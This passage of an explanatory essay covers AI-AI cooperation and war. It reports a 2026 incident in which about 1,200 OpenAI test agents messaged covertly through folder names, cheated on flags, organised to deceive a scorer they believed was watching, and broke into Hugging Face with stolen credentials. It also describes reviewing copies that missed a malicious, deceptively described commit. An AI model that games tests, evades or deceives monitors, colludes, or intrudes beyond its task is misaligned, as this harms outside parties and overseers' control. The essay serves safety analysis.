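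AI development could produce many such shifts in power, because capabilities can improve quickly and sometimes suddenly. Some agreements would also change the balance of power. An AI that lets people install an off switch becomes less able to enforce what they promised in return. Two AIs dividing the world's computers would have a similar problem if a small initial advantage let one improve faster.

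Several of Goldstein's reasons for expecting war come from differences between AI and people, such as how they analyse information and how quickly they decide. Two similarly built AIs might agree more easily about who would win and be better able to check each other's promises. Rival AIs could therefore find it easier to make peace with each other than with people. They would be most likely to fight when one was about to overtake the other and couldn't prove that it would keep its promises.

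If equally capable AIs did fight, they might not limit the war in ways that protect people. Goldstein points out that human enemies often limit their wars at obvious stopping places, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. They can also agree to spare each other's civilians, but an AI may have no civilians or cities. Two AIs at war might both want to preserve data centres and power stations but have no reason to spare the people nearby.

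Goldstein suggests that people could make peace with AI more likely by measuring its capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and giving AI systems a place in democratic institutions. An AI that could get much of what it wanted legally would gain less by joining a plot. But political rights would also give AI systems power, and people would have to be confident that the systems wouldn't use it to demand a better deal later.

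### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents cooperated on a large scale, without authorisation, to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. The investigators worked for METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

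The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. In an estimated 30–40% of the programs, the flag could not be retrieved through the specified flaw. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another, but they all downloaded software through the same internal system. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could create folders on that system and began leaving messages in the folder names. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

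According to Greenblatt (2026), the agents had found a way to cheat within four hours that let them work out any flag without breaking into the program. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them, so hundreds of agents joined projects to deceive it. A single agent organised much of this work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments from it, either directly or through others. Some agents recruited volunteers for experiments that could ruin the volunteers' chances of passing. The cooperation was far from perfect and sometimes broke down into conflict.

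The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find clues about how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working login details for the site online. By the next day, agents could run their own code on the company's servers. About 700 took part. Of the 533 who had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. Many agents stopped running on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. The agents had still not found a general way to fool the scorer.

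About 1,200 separate agents had found one another, and the size of the group surprised at least one investigator. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* describes earlier guesses that the agents had come from a single initial agent or from a test designed for several agents.

The incident is evidence that Drexler's limits on communication can be hard to enforce. The large number of agents didn't prevent collusion either. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, but the plan could work without all of them, so the agents that never used the message board didn't stop the others. Most of the other conditions also made collusion easier. Nearly all the participants were copies of one model, they could see one another's messages, and they had days to work together. But no agent in ExploitGym had the job of catching cheats, so the incident didn't test the opposing critics that Drexler recommends.

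Most of the agents' records in the investigation were too long for people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had them analysed by copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. In one case, an agent had used stolen login details to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The copy that reviewed the record didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found no specific evidence that it had lied on purpose, but they couldn't rule that out. They also found that the reviewing copies often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about, which makes a copy a poor critic even if it doesn't intend to collude.

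### Would rival developers' AIs do the same?

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal OpenAI research model, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident therefore shows that one company's agents can cooperate without permission, but not that they would cooperate with a rival company's agents.

The agents also had little reason to compete. They all wanted to pass a test, and one agent's success didn't make another fail. They could share a method of cheating without giving anything up, unlike two AIs that have to divide the world's computers between them, or a military AI that might lose the war it was supposed to win if it helped an enemy country's AI. Many of the agents that volunteered for risky experiments believed they had already spoiled their own chances of passing, so their sacrifice was smaller than it looks.

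OpenAI's training may explain some of the cooperation. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain situations, so they may have treated requests on the message board as instructions. The investigators didn't examine this possibility. If it is correct, another developer's AI might ignore the same requests, or follow them if it had similar training. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. That suggests the behaviour isn't unique to OpenAI's agents, but it doesn't show that agents from different companies would work together.

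The incident weakens the doubt raised in *Cooperation with and between AGIs* about whether AIs of roughly human ability would be good at understanding one another, at least when they are copies. Agents often seemed to understand messages that had too little context for an outsider, perhaps because they ran on the same model and were working on similar tasks. A company that uses a thousand copies of one AI as guards should plan for the possibility that they will all change sides together.

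Researchers could get stronger evidence about whether rival AIs would oppose each other by putting different developers' models on opposing sides, giving them a private way to communicate, and offering them something valuable for betraying their owners. They could then vary the rewards for colluding and for reporting the other side's offer. If the models still opposed each other when collusion offered a much larger reward, people would have more reason to rely on one AI to defend them against another.
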